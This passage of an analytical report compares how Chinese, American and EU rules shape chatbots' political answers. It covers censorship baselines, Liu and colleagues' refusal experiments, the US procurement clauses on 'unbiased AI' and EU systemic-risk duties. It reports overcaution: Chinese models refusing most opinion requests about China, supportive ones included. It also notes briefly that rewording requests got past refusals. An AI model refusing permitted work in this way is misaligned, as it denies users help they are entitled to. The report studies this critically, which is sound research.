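If a provider's lawyer and the official differ as much as these experts did, the official would condemn about 3.5% of the answers the lawyer had approved. In the single-question model, the provider refuses when the risk is above 0.5%, so it would refuse to give even an approved answer, at least if officials were sure to see it. The risk would be lower for everyday questions, because the questions in this test were about sensitive subjects.

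The automatic judges agreed with the experts' majority (kappa 0.927) more closely than the experts agreed with one another, probably because a majority vote hides dissent. A majority vote can also hide doubt about individual answers. In one case, GLM-4.7 was asked how someone could deliberately cause a health crisis to affect social order, and it gave a theoretical analysis. An automatic judge called the answer a violation, and the human feedback on that verdict was only "hard to say".

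## Whether refusals go further than the state's own censorship

A high refusal rate doesn't prove overcompliance. Many of Pan and Xu's questions are about censored events, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss them may be censoring no more than the state does. Proving overcompliance would also require measuring what the state suppresses and what it allows.

### What censors removed in 2011

The best-known measure of Chinese state censorship comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. In the first half of 2011, they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game. Censors removed about 13% of the posts, mostly within a day.

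The researchers had rated the political sensitivity of each topic in advance, but the ratings did little to predict censorship. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive. Removal depended much more on whether a post concerned an event with "collective action potential", meaning that it might lead people to act together without the government's direction. This category covered offline protests and crowds, people who had organised protests before, and nationalist feeling of a kind that had already brought people onto the streets.

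Online discussion tends to come in bursts after an event. King and colleagues found 87 bursts and compared the share of posts removed during each one with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential and fell slightly for government policies and other news.

Criticizing the state made no measurable difference to whether censors removed a post. They removed about 80% of posts on Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou, whether the posts attacked the state or supported it. On the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they removed about 10% either way. For example, they left up a post that called the one-child policy brutal but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's treatment of people whose homes it had demolished. The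 exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which censors removed at high rates all the time.

By this measure, a chatbot that refuses to explain a factory strike is roughly in line with the state, because a strike is collective action even if the user only wants to understand it. The chatbot would be stricter than the censors were in 2011 if it refused to discuss whether the one-child policy lowered the birth rate.

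### Doubts about the baseline

The state may have invited some of the criticism that survived. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts coincided with official campaigns inviting comments on proposed policies. The government may be less tolerant of complaints it did not invite. They conclude that a more conservative version of the original claim is justified.

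Censors also left many posts about collective action in place. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) searched 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found over 2.5 million that contained words associated with protests. When they read samples by hand, only 31% to 50% of the posts were about such events, depending on the type, and censors may have deleted some later, but that still leaves a very large number.

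State censorship may depend more on who writes a post than on what it says. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used leaked documents to study which users a social media company reported to the government. They found that the state permits open discussion but tries to control influential people outside the Party. A chatbot provider can't easily draw this distinction because it usually doesn't know whether a user will keep an answer private or share it with a million followers. A cautious provider might therefore treat every user as influential.

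The categories may also be too narrow. Yang (2024), in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*, examined around 28 million censored posts and found that censors also removed a substantial amount of non-political content. The 2011 figures cover only deletions, so they leave out posts that keyword filters blocked and posts that people were too frightened to write. A chatbot's refusal is more like a keyword block than a deletion, since it stops the text before anyone can read it.

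The biggest problem is probably that King and colleagues collected their data before Xi Jinping became leader, and official tolerance of gloomy opinions seems to have shrunk since. In September 2025 the CAC began a campaign against "negative emotions", including excessive pessimism. Shijie Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, reports that platforms responded to the campaign's vague criteria by indiscriminately deleting posts or limiting their reach. On the campaign's first day, the education commentator Zhang Xuefeng, who had 65 million followers, lost all his accounts. The authorities gave no reason, but he had often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find work. He was back online a month later, saying that every university subject had great potential.

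El País' *China quiere un 'mundo feliz' en internet* (2026) reports that the CAC's campaign for the 2026 Lunar New Year targeted posts that promoted the rejection of marriage or parenthood, or exaggerated "reproductive anxiety", although such posts don't organise anyone. A frank answer about why couples have so few children may therefore be riskier for a provider now than the 2011 data suggest.

Official totals don't show how much has changed. A deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department writes, in an article translated by Cowhig (2026), that campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items and led to action against 170 million accounts. These totals presumably include a lot of fraud and pornography.

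### Changing one part of a request

Liu and colleagues turned the distinction between organising and criticism into an experiment on chatbots. They wrote 216 requests from an "ordinary citizen" on 18 subjects, including the minimum wage, election procedures and rules on online speech. The requests on each subject varied in three ways:

- The setting was China, a foreign country or a fictional place.
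- The user wanted help either to organise a lawful, peaceful action or to research and write an opinion alone.
- The user either supported or opposed the government's policy.

For example, one user wanted to organise a strike against a new minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan. The other versions changed only the government and the names of the towns, which became Lyon and Marseille or the invented Riverton and Oakvale. The requests went to four Chinese and four American models in English.

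| Type of request | Refusals, Chinese models | Refusals, American models |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| About a foreign country | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| About a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Opinion only | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models often refused requests to organise, even in favour of the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for a policy, compared with 23.6% of requests to write in support of one. For requests opposing a policy, the figures were 65.7% and 41.7%. On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points and opposition raised it by 15, which broadly resembles the censors' priorities in 2011.

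The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign country | Effect of organising, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |

DeepSeek refused nearly everything about China, whether or not the user wanted to organise anyone. Some of the organising effect may also be unrelated to politics, because organising raised refusals by 8 points even for harmless community activities such as a charity book drive. The additional effect for political requests was about 19 points, but with only four models it was not statistically significant in the stricter of two tests (p = 0.26).

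### Opinions that organise nobody

The evidence of overcompliance comes from the opinion requests. The Chinese models refused 42% of those that criticised a government, even though the users weren't trying to recruit or coordinate anyone.

That figure is an average over all three settings, so it includes criticism of the French government and of imaginary ones. The rate for China must be much higher. The four models received 288 requests about China and refused 248. Even if they refused all 144 organising requests, they must also have refused 104 of the 144 opinion requests. At most 51 of those 104 were supportive, because the models refused only 51 supportive opinion requests across all three settings. They therefore refused at least 53 of the 72 critical ones, or 74%.

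The models also refused at least 32 of the 72 requests (44%) to write in support of Chinese government policy, since at most 72 of the 104 refusals can have been of critical requests.

Censors in 2011 removed only about 10% of posts on policies such as the one-child policy, but the comparison with the refusal rate is rough. The users in the experiment wanted to publish their opinions in local newspapers, which the Party controls much more tightly than blogs. Some of the topics, such as online speech and press registration, come close to criticism of the censors, which the state rarely tolerated even then. A few of the opinion requests also asked for a "strike brief", and the word "strike" could easily have triggered a keyword filter.

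These objections are less convincing for the supportive requests. A person who wants to write an article in favour of the minimum wage isn't organising or criticising anyone, and the article would break none of the eight prohibitions in the national standard. Officials might still dislike unofficial praise on subjects such as how China selects its leaders, but that can hardly explain all of these refusals.

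Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 18. This was partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, for example by giving a heavily qualified reply with only some of the requested help. They deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. When the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, the gap widened to 32 points. The models complied with many of the requests they had refused once the researchers reworded them, so a strict model isn't necessarily hard to get around.

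### Possible causes

To test the simplest explanation, that the models can't tell an opinion from an attempt to organise people, Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to label the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the models correctly labelled the opinion requests as non-organising 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to label most of the requests about organising in China, so the test doesn't show whether it can tell the two apart.

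The other three models also refused about a fifth of the requests that they had labelled as non-organising. (The labels were for the Chinese versions and the refusals for the English ones, so the match isn't exact.) The researchers therefore reject the explanation that the models can't tell organising requests from non-organising ones. This is convincing for the models but not for the providers' filters, whose blocks the study also counted as refusals. A crude filter may block an opinion that the model would have classified correctly.

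One of three other possible causes is collateral censorship, in which providers unsure of the rules block more than they have to. This fits the refusals of supportive opinions well, since a cautious provider may prefer to avoid Chinese politics altogether.

Another possible explanation is spillover from safety training. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with violence or a coup, and the models may also refuse requests that look similar. This could explain why the Chinese models refused 24% of requests about foreign countries. But it can't easily explain why the refusal rate rose to 86% when only the names changed.

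The last possible explanation is training data. Training on state media might make a model reluctant to criticise China's government but not to praise it, so this alone doesn't explain why the models refused so many supportive requests.

Liu and colleagues can't choose between these causes because they observed only what the models did, not how companies trained them or decided what was safe. The causes could also work together. Internal records, such as a provider's labelling rules, would be better evidence. If those rules required reviewers to reject every opinion about Chinese policy, the refusals would clearly be deliberate. If the rules allowed such opinions, training data or spillover would look more likely.

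### How far the pattern is Chinese

American models show the same two effects on a smaller scale, and Chinese liability can't be the direct cause. They refused about 45% of requests to organise something in China, and these made up nearly all their refusals. The refusals may have been meant to protect users from arrest, though the experiment didn't test this. American models refused almost no opinion requests, so in that respect they were closer to the selective censorship of 2011 than the Chinese models were.

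A broader comparison was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues gave the eight models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation, and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and American models 64.7%. For the other requests, the rates were 100% and 94.3%. The difference between the two gaps is

(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4 points

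This is weak evidence that Chinese models are especially cautious about politics, because the difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappears. The test is also a poor measure of censorship, because most people would want any chatbot to refuse to help rig an election.

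### What the state loses when a chatbot refuses criticism

An authoritarian government has reasons to let people complain. King and colleagues suggest that criticism on social media shows leaders what the public thinks of particular policies and officials, which helps them respond before discontent grows. Residents' complaints can also reveal failures that local officials have reason to hide from Beijing.

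Qin and colleagues found that Weibo posts about corruption helped predict which politicians would later face charges, up to a year before the first legal action. The researchers could also use posts to predict most of the protests and strikes in the study a day in advance. In 2013, the authorities in Chengdu noticed calls for a weekend demonstration against a chemical plant and turned Saturday and Sunday into working days. Only a few hundred people came, compared with more than 10,000 at a similar protest in Kunming on the same day.

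Tolerance is also risky for the state. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. This gives officials a reason to suppress organising, but much less reason to suppress complaints about pensions.

Liu and colleagues argue that a chatbot that refuses to help write such complaints keeps the state's restriction but loses the information the complaints would have given the authorities. This is plausible if people increasingly rely on chatbots to write their posts and petitions, since someone who can't get help may not bother to complain. The loss is probably modest for now, because a user can still write the complaint without help. The authorities may even learn something from the refused request, if the provider keeps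 a record and shares it.

The provider has little reason to care whether a complaint about a corrupt mayor would help Beijing. The central government would get the benefit, while the company that helped write the complaint would risk offending the mayor.

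## The American requirement that federal AI be truthful and neutral

The United States also has a requirement about the values in AI models, but it covers only the models that the federal government buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agencies to buy only large language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A company that sells nothing to the government can make its chatbot as partisan as it likes. (A law imposing neutrality on every chatbot would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech.)

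Officials then had to turn the two principles into contract terms, and the main contract clause went through three versions in seven months.

### The words open to dispute

Suppose an analyst at the federal housing department asks a model why banks reject Black mortgage applicants more often than white ones. The first principle requires the model to be truthful, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A careful answer would probably discuss income, debt and credit history, along with the evidence of discrimination.

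The second principle requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's definition of DEI includes both the suppression of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If the model tells the analyst that loan officers' unconscious bias may play a part, officials could disagree about whether this is a research finding that the first principle requires the model to report or the DEI that the second principle warns against.

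Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs. The word "intentionally" seems to exempt a slant that the model picked up by accident from its training text. But leaving the slant there after someone has pointed it out might look intentional.

The order exempts judgments that the user prompts or that are "readily accessible to the end user", so a speechwriter can ask for a one-sided speech. It also directs officials to let vendors meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The order is a good deal milder than its title suggests, since a developer could apparently keep an ideological judgment in its model and still comply by publishing it.

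### The government's case

The order argues that ideological bias makes AI less accurate and gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made similar images for people of other races. A third responded that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

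The first is an error that no federal museum would want in an exhibition, and the second is unequal treatment that a simple test could catch. The third is harder to use as a guide because either answer to its question is a moral judgment, and it isn't obvious what a neutral answer would be.

An agency has good reasons to want a tool that favours neither party, especially if the tool answers the public's questions. Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), presents the aim as protecting Americans from biased outputs. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump also encouraged all American companies, not just federal suppliers, to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

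### What vendors must hand over

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, 120 days to write instructions for agencies. OMB issued them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). OMB repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

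For each language model it buys, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate uses of the model from inappropriate ones;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and some test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or a developer guide;
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

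A vendor could supply all four without showing that its model is neutral. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, may ask for further disclosures, including the model's instructions for handling contested questions, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests and any changes made by a reseller.

An agency may also ask what training took place abroad and what changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. If asked, a vendor offering a Chinese model would have to disclose any training to uphold the core socialist values, and an American developer would have to disclose changes made for European law. OMB doesn't ban either kind of change.

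The memorandum does not set a passing score for bias tests. One test it mentions uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a political detail. Suppose a vendor asks its model for 200 speeches supporting Republican policies and 200 matching speeches supporting Democratic ones, and the model refuses 12 of the first set (6%) and 4 of the second (2%). One agency could accept this four-percentage-point gap and another could call it bias, and both would be following the memorandum.

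Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. OMB doesn't explain how an agency should decide whether a reported output violates them. If the housing analyst's colleague reports the answer about unconscious bias, someone at the agency has to settle the question the order left open.

Agencies should also make the relevant requirements "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays to decommission the model. Because the vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, it is unlikely to lose its contract over one bad answer.

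The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also says that neutrality matters less for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise, while the executive order has no expiry date.

### The Energy Department's definition

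The Department of Energy wrote its own, more detailed clause. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), its 8 May letter to contracting officers, defines a neutral system as one that won't "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior".

This is easier to test than a ban on dogma. The word "systematically" means one odd answer isn't a violation, and "default" leaves users free to ask for a partisan speech. But "viewpoint" is very broad. If a user asks whether carbon dioxide from power stations warms the climate, a truthful model will always answer yes, which systematically disfavours the viewpoint that carbon dioxide doesn't. The department presumably doesn't want to forbid accurate answers, but its clause doesn't specify whether truthfulness or neutrality takes priority.

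Contractors must test for ideological bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and must normally check every year that the system still complies. Prompt pairs suit tasks in which the two answers should match, such as summarising each party's energy plan at the same length and in the same tone. They are less useful for factual questions, because truthful answers can differ, for example when one administration leased more land for drilling than another. The department, like OMB, sets no limit on the size of the difference.

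A contractor that breaks the clause receives a written notice and a period to correct the fault. If it doesn't correct the fault, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in its evaluation of the contractor or terminate the contract. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level. It doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories, because the department found research harder to fit into the policy.

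### The March draft and the civil rights groups

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the government, so its terms may matter more than any one department's. It published a first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. The draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the two principles. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. It was stricter than the order on judgments that users prompt or can readily see, because it omitted the order's exception for them.

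The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and didn't have to reveal them. A contractor could therefore fail without learning which questions its model had got wrong. The draft also banned systems from refusing requests because of the company's own "discretionary policies". In the one-question model, this ban acts as a penalty for refusing, and it would have stopped a cautious vendor from blocking every political topic. It might also have overridden policies that prevent real harm.

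Civil rights and civil society groups responded on 31 March in a joint letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). They called the terms "unworkably vague" and argued that a literal ban on ideological judgments would cover Trump's "America First" platform, free speech and due process. These examples show that the wording is loose, but they don't identify the most likely dispute, because officials are unlikely to punish a chatbot for endorsing due process.

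The groups' argument about discrimination law is stronger. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, American law sometimes treats a practice as discriminatory because it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. The housing analyst might need a model to check whether a lender's formula rejects Black applicants at a higher rate for no good reason. The groups regard this as legal compliance, but they write that the administration has tried to roll back the doctrine. An official who shares the administration's view could well call the same analysis ideological. The groups wanted GSA to replace the neutrality duty with a duty to comply with civil rights laws.

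They also argued that nobody could enforce the neutrality duty because the draft didn't require companies to retrain their models. They seem to have misread the draft, since the sentence about retraining is part of the ban on refusals.

The groups also objected to a provision that would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether they had modified a system to comply with any foreign or commercial framework. They feared that companies would remove safeguards against discrimination to avoid having to disclose them. This is possible, but a company that sells the same model in Europe would still need the safeguards there, and maintaining two versions might cost more than making the disclosure.

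### The June draft and the contractors

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It dropped the ban on refusals and the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but tightened the main duty. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, and that the words "commercial efforts" were gone. The draft also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The government could still keep its benchmarks secret unless it used a finding of bias to justify action against the contractor.

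Many contractors are "integrators", which build a service around another company's model, like the homework app that calls Alibaba's model. A firm that runs a benefits helpline this way can't retrain the model. If the developer releases an update that changes the helpline's answers about immigrants, the firm may not know until a user complains.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made this its main objection to the neutrality duty. The Coalition, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued that integrators can't guarantee a model's neutrality and that large developers won't negotiate special terms with them. It called "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable, and expected contracting officers to apply the words inconsistently. It also objected that no available model can be guaranteed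 to be truthful.

The Coalition wanted contractors to be liable only for faults connected to their own actions. This is fair to the helpline firm, but the government might have nobody to hold responsible if it has no contract with the developer. The firm also chose the model and could have tested it first. The Coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, though the limits it describes are real.

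Larger companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also criticized the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

### The clause in force

GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the text replaced the whole framework of unbiased AI principles with a single duty to use reasonable efforts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the new wording, under which contractors design, train and configure a model to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

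| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Ideological neutrality | Required, with DEI as an example of dogma | Required, with no example | No express duty |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
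| Decommissioning costs after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Cap left to the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

On a $2 million order, a contractor would therefore pay at most $500,000 to decommission a model. The clause also covers fewer contracts than the drafts did. It applies when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and when government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Integrators are still responsible for models they don't control (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026), but they now have to show reasonable efforts instead of guaranteeing a result.

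Some of the old requirement survives. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists the principles. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". A paragraph on systemic racism would be unsolicited if the housing analyst had asked only for rejection rates, but it would arguably be part of the answer if the analyst had asked for causes.

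Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried that officials could label content ideological as a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still put political pressure on vendors, but would have less opportunity to do so under the shorter text.

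GSA couldn't remove the neutrality requirement altogether, because the executive order still requires agencies to put compliance with both principles into their contracts. The final clause contains something close to the truthfulness principle but no express version of the neutrality principle. An agency that buys through GSA may have to add its own neutrality term, so a company that sells to several agencies could face several definitions of neutrality. The wording may change again, since FedScoop reports that GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comments.

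### Whether developers changed their models

It is unclear whether any developer has changed a model in response to the order. The companies' objections to the GSA drafts are about liability, data and contract terms, so they aren't evidence of new training or different answers. A vendor can meet OMB's minimum requirements by submitting documents, so winning a federal contract isn't evidence of a changed model either.

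Developers face some indirect pressure through contractors. In July, Pullin and colleagues, who advise contractors, recommended that contractors check how their systems handle politically and socially sensitive questions and raise the matter with their AI suppliers. They also suggested recording cases in which a model declines a question relevant to government work. A developer that hears the same complaint from many contractors might adjust its model for all customers or make a separate version for the government.

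The easiest adjustment might be to make answers blander. A vendor that fears a finding of ideological content could train its model to list several views on mortgage rejections without assessing the evidence for any of them. The housing analyst would learn less from the answer, which would look neutral but might fall short of the truth-seeking principle.

Researchers could test whether this has happened by giving the same prompt pairs to versions of a model from before and after July 2025, and to the government and public versions where these differ. Even a clear shift could have other causes, because developers update their models often and private customers also complain about bias. As with the Chinese refusals, the companies' internal records would be better evidence.

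## European duties in general terms, and how the three systems compare

The American neutrality requirement applies only to what the government buys, while European Union (EU) law regulates companies that serve the public. Two laws require large providers to look for and reduce harm to broad public goods, such as democratic debate, but EU law doesn't specify which values chatbots must uphold. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers online services, including social networks and search engines, and the AI Act of 2024 covers AI models and the products built on them.

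### Risks to "civic discourse"

Suppose a French voter asks a chatbot, a week before an election, which party's tax plan would leave her better off. A wrong figure could mislead her, but a refusal would deprive her of information she is entitled to. Article 34 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers both harms. It requires the largest services to assess, at least once a year, "systemic risks" including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and on freedom of expression and information. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

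On paper, needless refusals are among the risks a provider has to assess. This gives the provider a small reason to answer, as China's cap on refusals does.

The DSA defines neither systemic risk nor civic discourse. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) attributes the lack of guidance on civic discourse to disagreement among member states about how responsible platforms should be for political speech. The companies therefore do much of the defining in the risk reports they write about themselves.

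A report doesn't settle whether a company has done enough. TikTok's report included eight pages on elections and civic discourse, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, still opened proceedings against the company after Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election amid allegations of online manipulation.

Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found that the companies' reports treat civic discourse mostly as a matter of protecting elections, with little about the marginalisation of minority views or people who are too nervous to speak. The reports also list many countermeasures without the figures needed to check whether they work. A review by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, hasn't helped much. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation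 measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report as largely descriptive and limited to risks that have already materialised.

The most detailed instructions for generative AI are in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which deal only with elections. They recommend that providers:

- base answers about elections on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities;
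- warn users about possible errors;
- test a system with internal and external experts before release;
- set measures of factual accuracy for answers about elections;
- filter prompts that break the company's own election rules.

The Commission let providers set their own accuracy targets and set no limit on refusals. A cautious company could send the French voter to an official website that explains how to vote but not how the tax plans compare. But in the guidelines, the Commission also tells companies to consider political expression, parody and satire when they restrict lawful but harmful content.

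### ChatGPT as a search engine

The strictest DSA duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies on the list of these services aren't American. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* explains that an outside auditor must also examine the service every year and that fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

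The designation is based on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. OpenAI counted 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU in the six months to March 2026, up 32% from 120.4 million in the previous six months. But ChatGPT often answers without searching. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that it searches for about 46% of prompts.

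It is unclear whether the duties cover the rest of ChatGPT. If ChatGPT looks up the parties' tax plans, the French voter's answer clearly comes from a search engine. If it answers from what the model learned in training, the law is less clear, although the voter may not notice any difference. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that both kinds of answer meet the same need for information, so the law should treat them alike. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests instead that the chat function could count as one of the search engine's "related systems", whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway.

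The designation may also make refusals easier to study. Vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI for work on systemic risks, and they could presumably ask how often ChatGPT declines questions about elections, which only the company knows at present.

The Commission has used the DSA against one chatbot, Grok, because it is part of the social network X. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared on X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Some of the images may have shown child abuse, so the case is a poor guide to how officials would treat a slanted answer about taxes.

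### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and attack.

The AI Act defines systemic risk to include negative effects on fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, an explanatory passage available at ai-act-law.eu, adds effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Some of this wording is nearly as broad as China's Article 4.

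However, the definition covers only risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread on a large scale. A one-sided answer to the French voter probably wouldn't qualify, because a much weaker model could also give one. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) concludes that even the bias AI tools introduce into what their users write is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

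The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) narrows the duty further. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Freedom of expression and democratic processes appear only as examples for companies to consider when they list other risks. Manipulation is the closest to political content, but it means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This might include thousands of personalised conversations designed to swing an election.

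Companies set their own limits on acceptable risk and must justify them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, a signatory also sends the EU's AI Office a report before launching a model. The report must describe the principles the model should follow and list the topics on which it should refuse instructions. Chinese providers submit something similar to their regulator when they file. But in Europe the company chooses the topics itself and doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch.

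Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the code but Meta hasn't. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal questions later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside testing and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and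 Anthropic about recent safety incidents. None of the questions described in these accounts concerns political answers, so if the AI Act makes chatbots more cautious about politics, it will probably be because companies fear what officials might ask later.

### American limits on vague laws and compelled speech

American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that vague laws punish people who had no fair warning and let officials enforce them arbitrarily. When a vague law restricts speech, people also avoid lawful speech that they would engage in if the boundary were clear. A provider refuses 300 harmless questions for the same reason. But the Court doesn't require perfect precision, and in the same case it upheld a ban on noise that disturbed schools, although the ban set no exact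 limit on loudness.

*Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964) is closer to the Chinese case. Washington State required teachers to swear that they would promote respect for the flag and the country's institutions, and "undivided allegiance" to the government. The Court struck the oath down because nobody could tell whether a teacher who sharply criticised government policy would break it, so a conscientious teacher might avoid such criticism altogether. A duty to uphold patriotism and harmony would probably be struck down for the same reason.

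It would also conflict with the ban on compelled speech. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court held that a school couldn't force children to salute the flag. That rule was already clear, so more precise wording would not have made it constitutional.

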